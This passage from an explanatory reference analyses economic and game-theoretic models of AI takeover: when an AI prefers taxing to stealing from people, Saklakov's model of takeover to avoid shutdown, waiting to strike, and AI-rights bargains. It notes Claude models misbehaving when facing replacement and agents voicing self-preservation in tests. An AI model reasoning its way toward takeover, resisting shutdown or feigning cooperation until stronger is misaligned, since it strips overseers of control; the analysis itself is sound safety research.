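The second design offers less protection than this suggests. An impatient AI steals everything once before people leave, so leaving protects them only from later thefts, and only if they survive the first. The model assumes they do, although losing all their food and energy could kill them. If the first theft killed everyone and nothing replaced their work, s would be zero and the threshold for taxing would fall from 0.67 to 0.6. An AI that depends on human workers thus has slightly more reason to avoid a theft that kills them than a theft that leaves them alive. But an AI with γ = 0.5 would still choose the deadly theft, worth 10 to it, over taxation,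 worth 8.

The three conditions do not always lead to the worst outcome either. When an impatient AI has only one chance to steal, all three hold, but people keep enough to live on because they foresee the theft and produce nothing worth stealing. In the third design, people cannot respond this way, and an impatient AI takes everything they have in every period.

The paper has received little published debate. In Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), Cowen welcomed it as a serious model of AI doom but did not endorse its conclusion. He wrote that the aim was to build up a literature, with no single paper as the final word. Economists and AI researchers have argued at greater length about whether human work will keep its value. That debate is relevant because the AI in the third design taxes people only if their work is worth more to it than anything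 that could replace them.

### When machines can do the work

Suppose the AI can seize people's land and mines and run them with machines. Its income after a theft, s, then includes what the machines produce, minus the cost of running them. The table shows how the AI's choice changes as s rises, with S = 10 and T = 4 as before.

| s | Lowest γ at which the AI taxes | Value of theft at γ = 0.9 | Value of taxation at γ = 0.9 |
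|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 19 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 37 | 40 |
| 4 | none | 46 | 40 |
| 5 | none | 55 | 40 |

If s is at least T, theft doesn't lower the AI's later income, so no γ below 1 makes it prefer to tax. If s is greater than T, a more patient AI has more to gain from theft. With s = 5, theft is worth 15 more than taxation at γ = 0.9, and 105 more at γ = 0.99. Thompson's assumption that T is greater than s rules out these cases.

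A patient AI could plan to tax people while it still needed them, use the proceeds to build machines, and take everything once the machines could replace them. Many years of moderate taxation would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which does not rely on human inputs. He expects it to have little reason to steal, but says it might still do great harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for example through pollution. Humans might then be able to pay it to stop. But an AI that has no use for human workers may still want the land, energy and metal that humans depend on. To pay it, people would need to own something it wanted and could not take.

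### Comparative advantage and its limits

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but it could use the same processing power to design nanomachines or work on interstellar engineering. People's alternatives to mining are less valuable, so the AI gains more by leaving the mining to them.

The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives an example in which the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns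 for 15 hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the example to show that Ricardo's law assumes Sylvania's workers will go on existing, whether or not their work pays for what they need to live. After cars arrived, it was not always profitable to feed horses enough to keep them alive. People need land and sunlight, which a superintelligence could use for something else. Suppose a plot of land feeds a miner who pays the AI 4 units a year in tax, while machines on the same plot would bring it 7 after running costs. The AI gains 3 units a year by taking the plot, even if the miner still has a comparative advantage in mining.

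Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth merely because the solar system is large. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, it would give up less than one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but he still has no reason to hand it over. The comparison assumes that the AI does not care about people at all. If it cared about them even slightly, it might leave them their sunlight, because it would gain so little by taking it.

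Wages could also fall too low for people to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace people in every kind of work. Comparative advantage implies that people and AGIs can both gain from trade, but people might not gain enough to buy food. If the number of AGIs keeps growing while land and energy stay fixed, each additional worker eventually adds less to output. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. The essay gives a rough estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

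Epoch AI acknowledges that new technology could keep wages high for many years, and that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity if wages collapsed. A ruling AI like the one Thompson describes could take those sources of income as well.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Human work always has some value because it saves computing power that has other uses, and wages are on average higher than before AGI. But wages cannot rise above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero as the economy grows.

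Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage would not reserve essential work for people. If only humans did a task that growth depended on, their limited output would eventually hold back the whole economy, so computers would have to do that task too. The limit on wages also limits the part of T that an AI can collect by taxing human work. Growing computing power does not limit s in the same way, so s could eventually overtake T.

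*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds that people still have an advantage in checking AI agents' work and choosing the agents' goals. Both tasks draw on people's experience of the physical world. The paper treats this advantage as provisional, because agents may learn to simulate the world well enough to do without that experience. A misaligned superintelligence already has its own goals, so it would not pay people to choose them, though it might still find people useful for checking its work.

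An AI that can use force has no need to trade. This is the main point of *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. In Ricardo's model, each country trades because it does better than it would alone, which assumes that it can choose to be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want people in both countries to do the work they were relatively best at, but he would decide whether the Portuguese benefited.

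The objection is strong against anyone who expects a superintelligence to trade peacefully because of comparative advantage. It is weaker against Thompson's third design, where the AI taxes people without their consent and comparative advantage explains only why they produce something worth taxing. A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a more serious problem for Thompson, using the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner using $77 worth of ingredients. Supervision, delays and mistakes could make the toddler's help worth less than nothing, and human help might be worth as little to a superintelligence.

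### How people would live under a restrained AI

Even when the ruling AI prefers taxation to theft, it leaves people only as much as maximises its own income. Olson's autocrat raises taxes until a further increase would reduce output so much that he would collect less. Suppose people would produce 16 units if untaxed, and output falls linearly to zero as the tax rate rises to 100%. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 8 units and it takes 4. They keep the other 4, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

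Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time, and would avoid torturing them insofar as torture reduced their output. Olson's stationary bandit has a similar reason to forbid murder, because he collects taxes from every subject. Neither argument protects people who are too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them would make others less productive.

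Thompson writes that humanity avoids catastrophe under such a ruler, meaning that the AI leaves people enough to go on producing. But they have permanently lost control over the AI and their own property. The third design therefore begins after a successful takeover, and the AI's patience affects only how it treats the people it rules.

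## An AI that may be shut down

Thompson's AI takes power to get zinc. An AI might also take power to stop humans from switching it off before it finishes its work, and Saklakov models this motive in isolation. In his model, the AI does the same work after a takeover as before and gains no extra resources, so its only reason to take over is to end the risk of shutdown.

### Staying under human control or taking over

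The AI earns a reward r in every time step in which it runs. As long as humans control it, they switch it off with probability p in each step. Shutdown is permanent, and the AI earns nothing afterwards. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds. A takeover lasts one step, in which the AI earns no reward and loses C. From the next step on, it earns r in every step and nobody can switch it off.

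Suppose the AI never takes over. It earns r in the first step for certain, is still running in the second with probability 1−p, and in the third with probability (1−p)². Its peaceful future is therefore worth

r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + … = r/(1−γ(1−p)).

This is the formula r/(1−γ) for an endless stream of rewards, with γ(1−p) in place of γ. An AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown in each step values its peaceful future as much as an AI with no shutdown risk and a γ of about 0.98 would. That future is worth about 50r, compared with 100r without the risk.

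A takeover in the first step is worth

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1−γ).

Saklakov calls the second value minus the first the confrontation incentive, Δ. The AI takes over if Δ is positive. Rearranging the terms makes the motive easier to see:

Δ = L − (C + r), where L = r/(1−γ) − r/(1−γ(1−p)).

L is the value the AI expects to lose through shutdown. By taking over, the AI avoids losing L but gives up C and one step's reward. If humans never switch the AI off, L is zero and the AI only loses by taking over, however patient it is.

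The AI could also cooperate for n steps and then take over. With g = γ(1−p), that plan is worth (1−gⁿ) times the peaceful value plus gⁿ times the takeover value. A weighted average of two values never exceeds the larger one, so the AI does best by taking over either immediately or never.

### How much the AI would give up to be safe

Let r = 1, so that C counts steps of lost reward. Setting Δ to zero and solving for C gives the highest cost at which the AI would still take over:

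C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it is 9 − 5.26 = 3.74. The more patient AI would therefore give up about 13 times as many steps of reward to escape a risk one-tenth the size.

There is also a threshold for patience. If a takeover costs nothing, the AI breaks even when

γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

Multiplying out gives γ − γ²(1−p) = 1 − γ, which rearranges to (1−γ)² = pγ². Taking square roots gives 1 − γ = γ√p, and so

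γ* = 1/(1+√p).

At p = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.91. Any cost above zero raises it.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. If a step is a day, an AI with γ = 0.99 values a reward a year away at less than 3% of an immediate one. If a step is a year, the same AI values a reward a century away at about 37% of an immediate one.

The next table shows how C* depends on the shutdown probability. Where C* is negative, the AI would stay peaceful even if a takeover had zero cost.

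| p | C* at γ = 0.99 | C* at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 8.0 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | 48.75 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 89.8 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 97.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 98 | 8 |

A risk p of 1% per step gives the patient AI about half of the largest possible incentive. If humans cut p from 10% to 1%, the AI would still accept a loss of up to 48.75 to take the catastrophic action. To remove the incentive when the action involves no loss, they would have to reduce p to about 1 in 10,000 per step.

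A higher p never deters the AI in this model, because the AI can always act before humans do. In reality, a government that quickly switched off suspicious systems might catch some before they could take over.

### Saklakov's six scenarios

Saklakov illustrates the thresholds with six cases.

| Scenario | γ | p | C | Δ | Does takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very far-sighted, low risk, low cost | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | +47.8 | Yes |
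| Very far-sighted, low risk, high cost | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | −1.3 | No |
| Far-sighted, moderate risk, moderate cost | 0.9 | 0.10 | 3 | +0.74 | Yes |
| Far-sighted, moderate risk, higher cost | 0.9 | 0.10 | 5 | −1.26 | No |
| Short-sighted, high risk, low cost | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | −1.33 | No |
| Short-sighted, high risk, no cost | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.33 | No |

For the very far-sighted AI, the two scenarios differ only in cost, which is above 48.75 in the high-cost scenario and below it in the low-cost one. The AI stays peaceful when the cost is high, but a rise in p from 1% to 1.1% would make takeover the better choice there too. The choice of takeover when the cost is low is much less sensitive to the parameters. The AI would stay peaceful only if p fell to about 0.02%, or γ to about 0.94.

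Cost also determines the outcome in the two cases with γ = 0.9, where takeover is worthwhile only at a cost below 3.74. At a cost of 5, it would become worthwhile if p rose above about 17%, or if γ rose above about 0.914. At a cost of 3, it would stop being worthwhile if p fell below about 7%.

The short-sighted AI stays peaceful because it gives so little weight to later steps. Removing the penalty for takeover does not change its choice. Neither would raising p, because at γ = 0.5 a penalty-free takeover only matches the expected reward of staying peaceful when shutdown is certain. A more patient AI would take over at p = 0.5 if γ were above about 0.59 with no penalty, or above about 0.72 with a penalty of 1. Saklakov labels the no-penalty case at γ = 0.5 roughly "indifferent", but the AI would lose a quarter of its expected reward by taking over.

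To allow for measurement error, Saklakov counts an incentive as significant only if takeover raises the AI's expected reward by at least 5%, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The gains in both positive cases, about 95% and 14%, are well above this threshold. But in the close case, overseers would need to know p to within a tenth of a percentage point to be sure which option the AI would choose.

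They would also have to solve the AI's own planning problem to calculate Δ. Saklakov cites proofs that planning with incomplete information about the world is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Those proofs concern the worst case, and he accepts that practical problems often have structure that makes them easier.

### Do almost all reward functions favour takeover?

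Saklakov also claims, more broadly, that for almost all reward functions a misaligned AI eventually has a positive incentive to take over, and that the only exceptions are pathological reward functions that favour shutdown. Four of his six scenarios contradict this, because Δ is negative in them even though the AI has an ordinary reward function that gives a reward of r for every step of operation.

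An AI that receives no reward after shutdown would prefer to keep running if that required no sacrifice. The mistake in the argument is to treat this preference as a willingness to accept any loss to remove a small risk of shutdown. C* is the largest loss the AI would accept. Saklakov does prove that, for any fixed C and any fixed p above zero, a sufficiently patient AI takes over. As γ approaches 1, the value of the peaceful future approaches r/p, while the value of a takeover grows without limit.

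Even the preference for running depends on r being positive. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids certain death if none of its rewards is negative, and seeks death if all of them are. Adding the same constant to every reward usually leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them because the reward after death stays at zero. Negative rewards are not unusual, since designers often penalise a system for each step to make it work faster.

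Suppose r is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, with γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 10. The AI takes over only if 48.75r is greater than 10, so r must be above about 0.21. That happens in about 40% of cases, which is a serious risk but far from almost all cases.

Saklakov bases the broad claim on a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their result on shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward without discounting. They use "most" reward functions to mean only that, for any given reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as oppose it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems do not show that AIs would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

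### An aligned AI, by definition

Saklakov offers a theorem that an aligned AI never takes over, whatever the value of p. This follows directly from his definition of an aligned AI as one whose C exceeds any possible gain. The theorem doesn't help developers build or recognise such an AI.

C* is highest when shutdown is certain, where it equals γ/(1−γ) − 1, so a penalty C above that keeps the AI peaceful at every value of p. This maximum is 98 steps of reward at γ = 0.99 but 998 at γ = 0.999, so a one-off penalty that restrains one AI may not restrain a more patient one. A loss of more than r in every step after the takeover makes takeover a bad choice however patient the AI is. Saklakov treats such a loss as equivalent to a large C, but a fixed C doesn't have this effect.

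He also describes the aligned AI as corrigible, meaning that it accepts shutdown and correction. The model supports only part of this claim, because the AI in it can only cooperate or take over. A real system might also hide its mistakes or persuade its operators to keep it on, and a penalty on takeover would not apply to either.

### When a takeover can fail or bring new resources

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates its appeal to the AI, and that it brings the AI nothing beyond safety, which understates that appeal. The following extension, which is original to this reference, relaxes both assumptions.

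Let the takeover succeed with probability q, and let failure be worth 0 because humans then shut the AI down. Success multiplies the reward in every later step by k, so k = 1 is the original model and k = 10 means that the AI does ten times as well once it controls everything. The AI pays C whether or not the attempt works. With r = 1, an attempt is worth

−C + qkγ/(1−γ).

The AI attempts it if this exceeds the peaceful value 1/(1−γ(1−p)), that is, if

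q > (C + 1/(1−γ(1−p))) × (1−γ)/(kγ).

If γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 1, the first bracket is 1 + 50.25 = 51.25 and success is worth 99k. The AI therefore needs a chance of success above 51.25/(99k), which is about 0.52 when k = 1 and about 0.05 when k = 10. The table gives the break-even chance for other values of p, with the same γ and C.

| p | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | 0.51 | 0.10 |
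| 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Either a risk of shutdown, which lowers the value of peace, or extra resources, which raise the value of success, can be enough to motivate takeover. An AI that would gain no extra resources but faces a 10% risk of shutdown in each step needs about a 10% chance of success for takeover to be worth attempting. The threshold is about the same for an AI that will never be switched off but stands to gain tenfold.

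A believable promise never to switch the AI off would therefore remove only one of its motives. With p = 0 and certain success, the AI still takes over if doing so raises its later reward by slightly more than 2%. An AI that already has all the resources it can use, like the AIs in Gans's jungle economy whose utility has a reachable ceiling, may still take over to avoid being switched off.

The factor k multiplies reward, and an AI that is risk-averse in resources gets less than ten times the reward from ten times the resources. If its reward grows with the square root of its resources, a tenfold gain makes k about 3.2. At p = 0, this raises the break-even chance from 0.10 to about 0.32.

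### Making shutdown less likely or less costly

An AI may be able to reduce p without fighting anyone. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) replies to Saklakov that an advanced AI could cooperate with people while it built an industrial base away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. At first, the AI would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. As it learned to make these itself, humans would lose the means to shut it down, and p would fall towards zero.

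Potapov argues that the other terms would also favour cooperation in the early years. Fighting would cut the AI off from the factories it still needed, which would raise C, and the AI would earn more reward by cooperating than by being hostile and in hiding. A patient AI might then favour peace, if peace were the faster way to independence.

The argument is qualitative, but Saklakov's formulas allow a rough check. Suppose γ = 0.99, and p is 0.01 for twenty steps and zero after that. The peaceful future is then worth about 83.5 instead of 50.25, and C* falls from 48.75 to about 15.5. The prospect of safety removes most of the incentive to take over, though an AI that would lose little by doing so still would. The calculation doesn't depend on Mars. Any route by which the AI expected to become safe, including a growing record of trust, would have the same effect.

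The prospect of safety does not reduce the AI's incentive to gain resources. Potapov expects this incentive to weaken too, because an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would need Earth less. The extension gives this some support. If Earth's sunlight is worth less than one part in two billion to an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors, as Yudkowsky estimates, then the AI would gain less by seizing it than it would lose in a fight that took away even one step's reward, unless it was extraordinarily patient. But the AI would reach that position only after decades of growth, and Earth would be worth far more to it in the meantime.

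Potapov also concedes that humans may be unable to credibly promise lasting cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't exploit a later opportunity. If the plan works, people still lose control over the AI, though slowly and without violence. Potapov accepts that how the AI treats them would then depend on its goals.

Developers can also try to reduce how much the AI loses if it is shut down. Suppose shutdown leaves the AI with half the value of an endless stream of rewards, perhaps because it expects to run again later. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the expected loss L halves, and C* falls from 48.75 to about 23.9.

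Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken a step in this direction. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons is that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but does not commit to acting on them. It went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model, and Anthropic publishes essays the model writes.

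In Saklakov's terms, storing an AI's weights reduces its loss from shutdown only if it expects somebody to run them again and running later serves its goal. An AI with a task to finish this week loses as much as it would if its weights were deleted. Real systems may also resist shutdown for reasons other than their task. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests on language-model agents, the agents cited their own fate in 37% of self-preservation episodes and their task in 30%.

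Another approach is to build an AI that has no preference about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. The training rewarded the agents for choosing each available length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever length they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

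Thorstad objects that these agents perform much worse. An agent that is neutral about length will often end a game early when a longer one would bring in many more coins, and a designer can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins to the longer game. Neutrality also doesn't remove the incentive to gain resources. Over five steps, ignoring discounting, peace brings an AI 5 units of reward, while a takeover that is sure to succeed, with C = 1 and k = 10, brings 39, so an AI that compared only futures of the same length could still prefer the takeover.

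### When a shutdown carries information

Shutdown in Saklakov's model comes at random and gives the AI no reason to think it was doing anything wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this assumption matters. It describes a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the human free to switch the robot off.

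Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth 10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan to a human who knows which case is true, she stops the plan only if it is bad, so proposing is worth 6. The robot therefore does best by proposing the plan and keeping its off switch. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, proposing would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

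The human need not be infallible. If she judges correctly with probability a, proposing is worth 6a − 4(1−a) = 10a − 4, which beats acting at once when a is above 0.6. But a robot that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by asking, and does worse on average if she might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

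Thorstad applies similar reasoning to catastrophes. If people urgently ask an AI to shut down, their request is evidence that continuing could end very badly, so an AI that cares about such outcomes may prefer to stop. Formal arguments that the AI would resist have to assume that it badly misunderstands what people want or largely doesn't care. Thorstad thinks this is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

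This is a good reply to anyone who expects nearly every AI to resist shutdown. It has less force against Saklakov's model, which assumes a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human welfare. When humans try to switch off a paperclip maker, it learns that they dislike what it is doing, but not that paperclips are worth any less. The main question is how likely developers are to build an AI that indifferent to human welfare.

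### Waiting for a better moment

The AI in Saklakov's model either takes over at once or never does, because waiting changes neither its strength nor its costs. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI grew more capable over time. That case would also be more worrying, because the AI might cooperate for a while and attack later.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and a takeover loses the AI 20 units of utility now but only 5 in ten steps' time. Taking over now is worth 99 − 20 = 79. Cooperating for ten steps and then taking over is worth about 86, after allowing for the chance that humans switch the AI off in the meantime. The AI therefore waits, and humans can't infer from its good behaviour during those ten steps what it will do next. If p is 0.05 instead, waiting is worth only about 59, so the AI takes over immediately.

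A forum post, *Can the AI afford to wait?*, makes the same point about threats other than shutdown. Further training might replace the AI's goal with a different one, which would be as bad for the original goal as switching the AI off, or developers might abandon the model. The post suggests that an AI that understood these risks might try to seize power earlier, while it was less capable. Humans would have a better chance of defeating such an attempt but less time to prepare for it.

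Saklakov keeps p fixed throughout these calculations, but people who suspected an AI of waiting for a better time to act would have good reason to raise p. A separate theorem in his paper covers the case where humans may strike first.

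## An AI and a government that may each strike first

A government that expected a takeover would try to stop it, and an AI that foresaw this would have more reason to act early. Human caution can therefore provoke an attack. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent both sides' decisions together.

### Trust or pre-empt, cooperate or fight

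Saklakov describes a game between humans and an AI. The humans either trust the AI or pre-empt, which means trying to shut it down before it acts. The AI either cooperates or fights. Saklakov gives the payoffs only in words such as "high" and "low", so the numbers in this table are invented to fit. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 6 | −20, 8 |
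| Humans pre-empt | 4, 0 | −2, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the AI cooperates, the humans' best response is to trust it, which gives them 10 rather than 4. If the AI fights, their best response is to pre-empt, which gives them −2 rather than −20. The AI does better by fighting whether the humans trust it (8 against 6) or pre-empt (1 against 0).

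In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium here is pre-empt and fight. Both players would do better with trust and cooperation, which would give them 10 and 6 instead of −2 and 1.

In this example, the AI's confrontation incentive Δ is 8 − 6 = 2. Saklakov's theorem states that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if Δ is zero or more, and that one can exist if Δ is negative. The theorem assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's incentives.

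The claim about negative Δ is correct. If a takeover is worth 5 to the AI instead of 8, its best response to trust is to cooperate, and trust and cooperation form an equilibrium. But pre-empt and fight is still an equilibrium, because an AI under attack gets 1 by resisting and 0 by submitting. So an AI that prefers peace may fight because it expects an attack, and humans may attack because they expect it to fight. With these payoffs, humans should trust the AI only if they think the chance it will fight is below 25%. Saklakov therefore argues that an AI's alignment has to be evident to humans as well as real.

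### Where the theorem goes too far

If a takeover is worth exactly 6, Δ is zero, and an AI that humans trust gets 6 whether it cooperates or fights. Cooperating is therefore a best response to trust, and trust is the best response to cooperation, so the two form a Nash equilibrium. An indifferent AI might fight anyway, which is a good reason to call the peace fragile, but Saklakov is wrong to conclude from this that it isn't an equilibrium.

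When Δ is positive, peace is not an equilibrium, but that does not make conflict certain. Saklakov says only that the AI's payoff from fighting a government that pre-empts is "low", and the result depends on whether that payoff is above or below the 0 that the AI gets by submitting to shutdown. Suppose it is −2 instead of 1, perhaps because a lost war would destroy things the AI cares about. Then no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If humans trust the AI, it fights, so they would rather pre-empt. If they pre-empt, it submits, so they would rather trust it.

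The game still has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Humans pre-empt with probability 1/2 and the AI fights with probability 1/4. Humans then expect a payoff of 2.5 whether they trust or pre-empt, and the AI expects 3 whether it cooperates or fights, so neither player can do better by changing its odds. Neither side strikes in 37.5% of cases. In another 37.5%, humans shut down an AI that would have cooperated. In 12.5%, humans trust the AI and it takes over, and in the remaining 12.5% the two sides fight.

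Conflict is therefore likely but not certain. Saklakov's conclusion is more plausible over a longer period, because if the two sides faced the same choice each year at these odds, the chance of three years without a strike would be about 5%.

In this version, humans pre-empt more often when takeover is more attractive to the AI, even though the AI is no more likely to fight. If the value of takeover to the AI rises from 8 to 12, the probability that humans pre-empt rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the probability that the AI fights stays at 1/4. Humans therefore shut down more AIs that would have cooperated.

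### When both sides gain by attacking

Humans in Saklakov's game would rather keep a cooperative AI than shut it down. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a less hopeful position, with misaligned AIs of roughly human ability that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. Current law treats an AI as its owner's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40%, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the state would help the company if the first AI resisted.

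In the model, an attack by humans can include shutting down the AI, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side can instead ignore the other. The humans' payoff is again listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

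Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. It gets 5000 instead of 3000 if the other does not attack, and 1000 instead of 0 if the other does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The main difference from Saklakov's game is that humans gain by attacking a peaceful AI. This is plausible if the AI spends its time on its own goals, using computers that people want back, but much less so if it does useful work for them. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind to escape.

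Threatening the AI with punishment has little effect, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help. Suppose such a right raises the AI's payoff from obeying from 0 to 1500, and lowers the humans' payoff from exploiting it from 5000 to 3500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting (1500 against 1000), and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone (3500 against 3000), so obeying and exploiting form an equilibrium.

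Whether the arrangement works depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer of this kind would work. The AI would need more than 1000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if humans left the AI alone, it would attack them. Humans would also have to give up value to honour the right, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

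### How contracts are meant to keep the peace

A promise between the two sides not to attack would be unenforceable, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce a small bargain like this, and property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating what the AI earned.

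In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5001, slightly more than the 5000 it would gain from a one-sided attack. The best response to a partner who keeps trading is then to keep trading.

Attacking is still the best response to an attack, however, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein recognise that they have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other does. Suppose continued trade is worth W in total to the AI. With their other payoffs unchanged, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance that humans will trade too is above 1000/(W − 4000). At W = 5001, where trade is barely better than conquest, that threshold is 99.9%, so the prospect of trade would do little to keep the peace. The threshold falls to 50% at W = 6000 and about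 17% at W = 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that law matters even if both sides would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict, because each side also needs a reason to expect peace from the other, and law can supply one. They favour granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could exploit weak AIs, so choosing to pay them instead would be evidence that humans meant to cooperate later.

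Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only increase the number of exchanges needed to make trade worth more than an attack. But with a discount factor of γ, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth 3/(1−γ), which exceeds the 5000 from an attack only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.99 the series is worth 300, and each period's trade would have to be worth more than 50 for the total to exceed 5000. That might be realistic, since they expect billions of agreements and many could happen at once.

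Salib and Goldstein also assume that once an AI or a government attacks, its gains from earlier trades no longer count. In a three-round example in the paper's appendix, each trade is worth 4 and a one-sided attack gives the attacker a total of 10. After two trades, a third brings the total to 12, which is more than the attack gives. But an AI that kept the 8 it had already earned would reach 18 by attacking in the last round. Trade is safer if nobody knows when it will end, as they require in their main model, and if future trade is always worth more than an attack.

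### Would rights make an AI more dangerous?

The AI keeps trading only while people have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage here, and add that the outcome depends on which resource limits the AI. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live, but an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

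An AI with property rights could use what it owns to become stronger. One reply is that without rights the AI would attack at once, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. The law could also forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Humans could build a system that would cripple chip production if an AI defeated them, which would make victory less valuable to the AI.

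The claim that rights only delay a conflict depends on the assumption that an AI without rights would certainly attack. In Saklakov's game, peace is possible without rights when Δ is negative. Delay can also leave humans worse off, since Salib and Goldstein concede that humans might have defeated the AI while it was weaker and would have no chance against it later.

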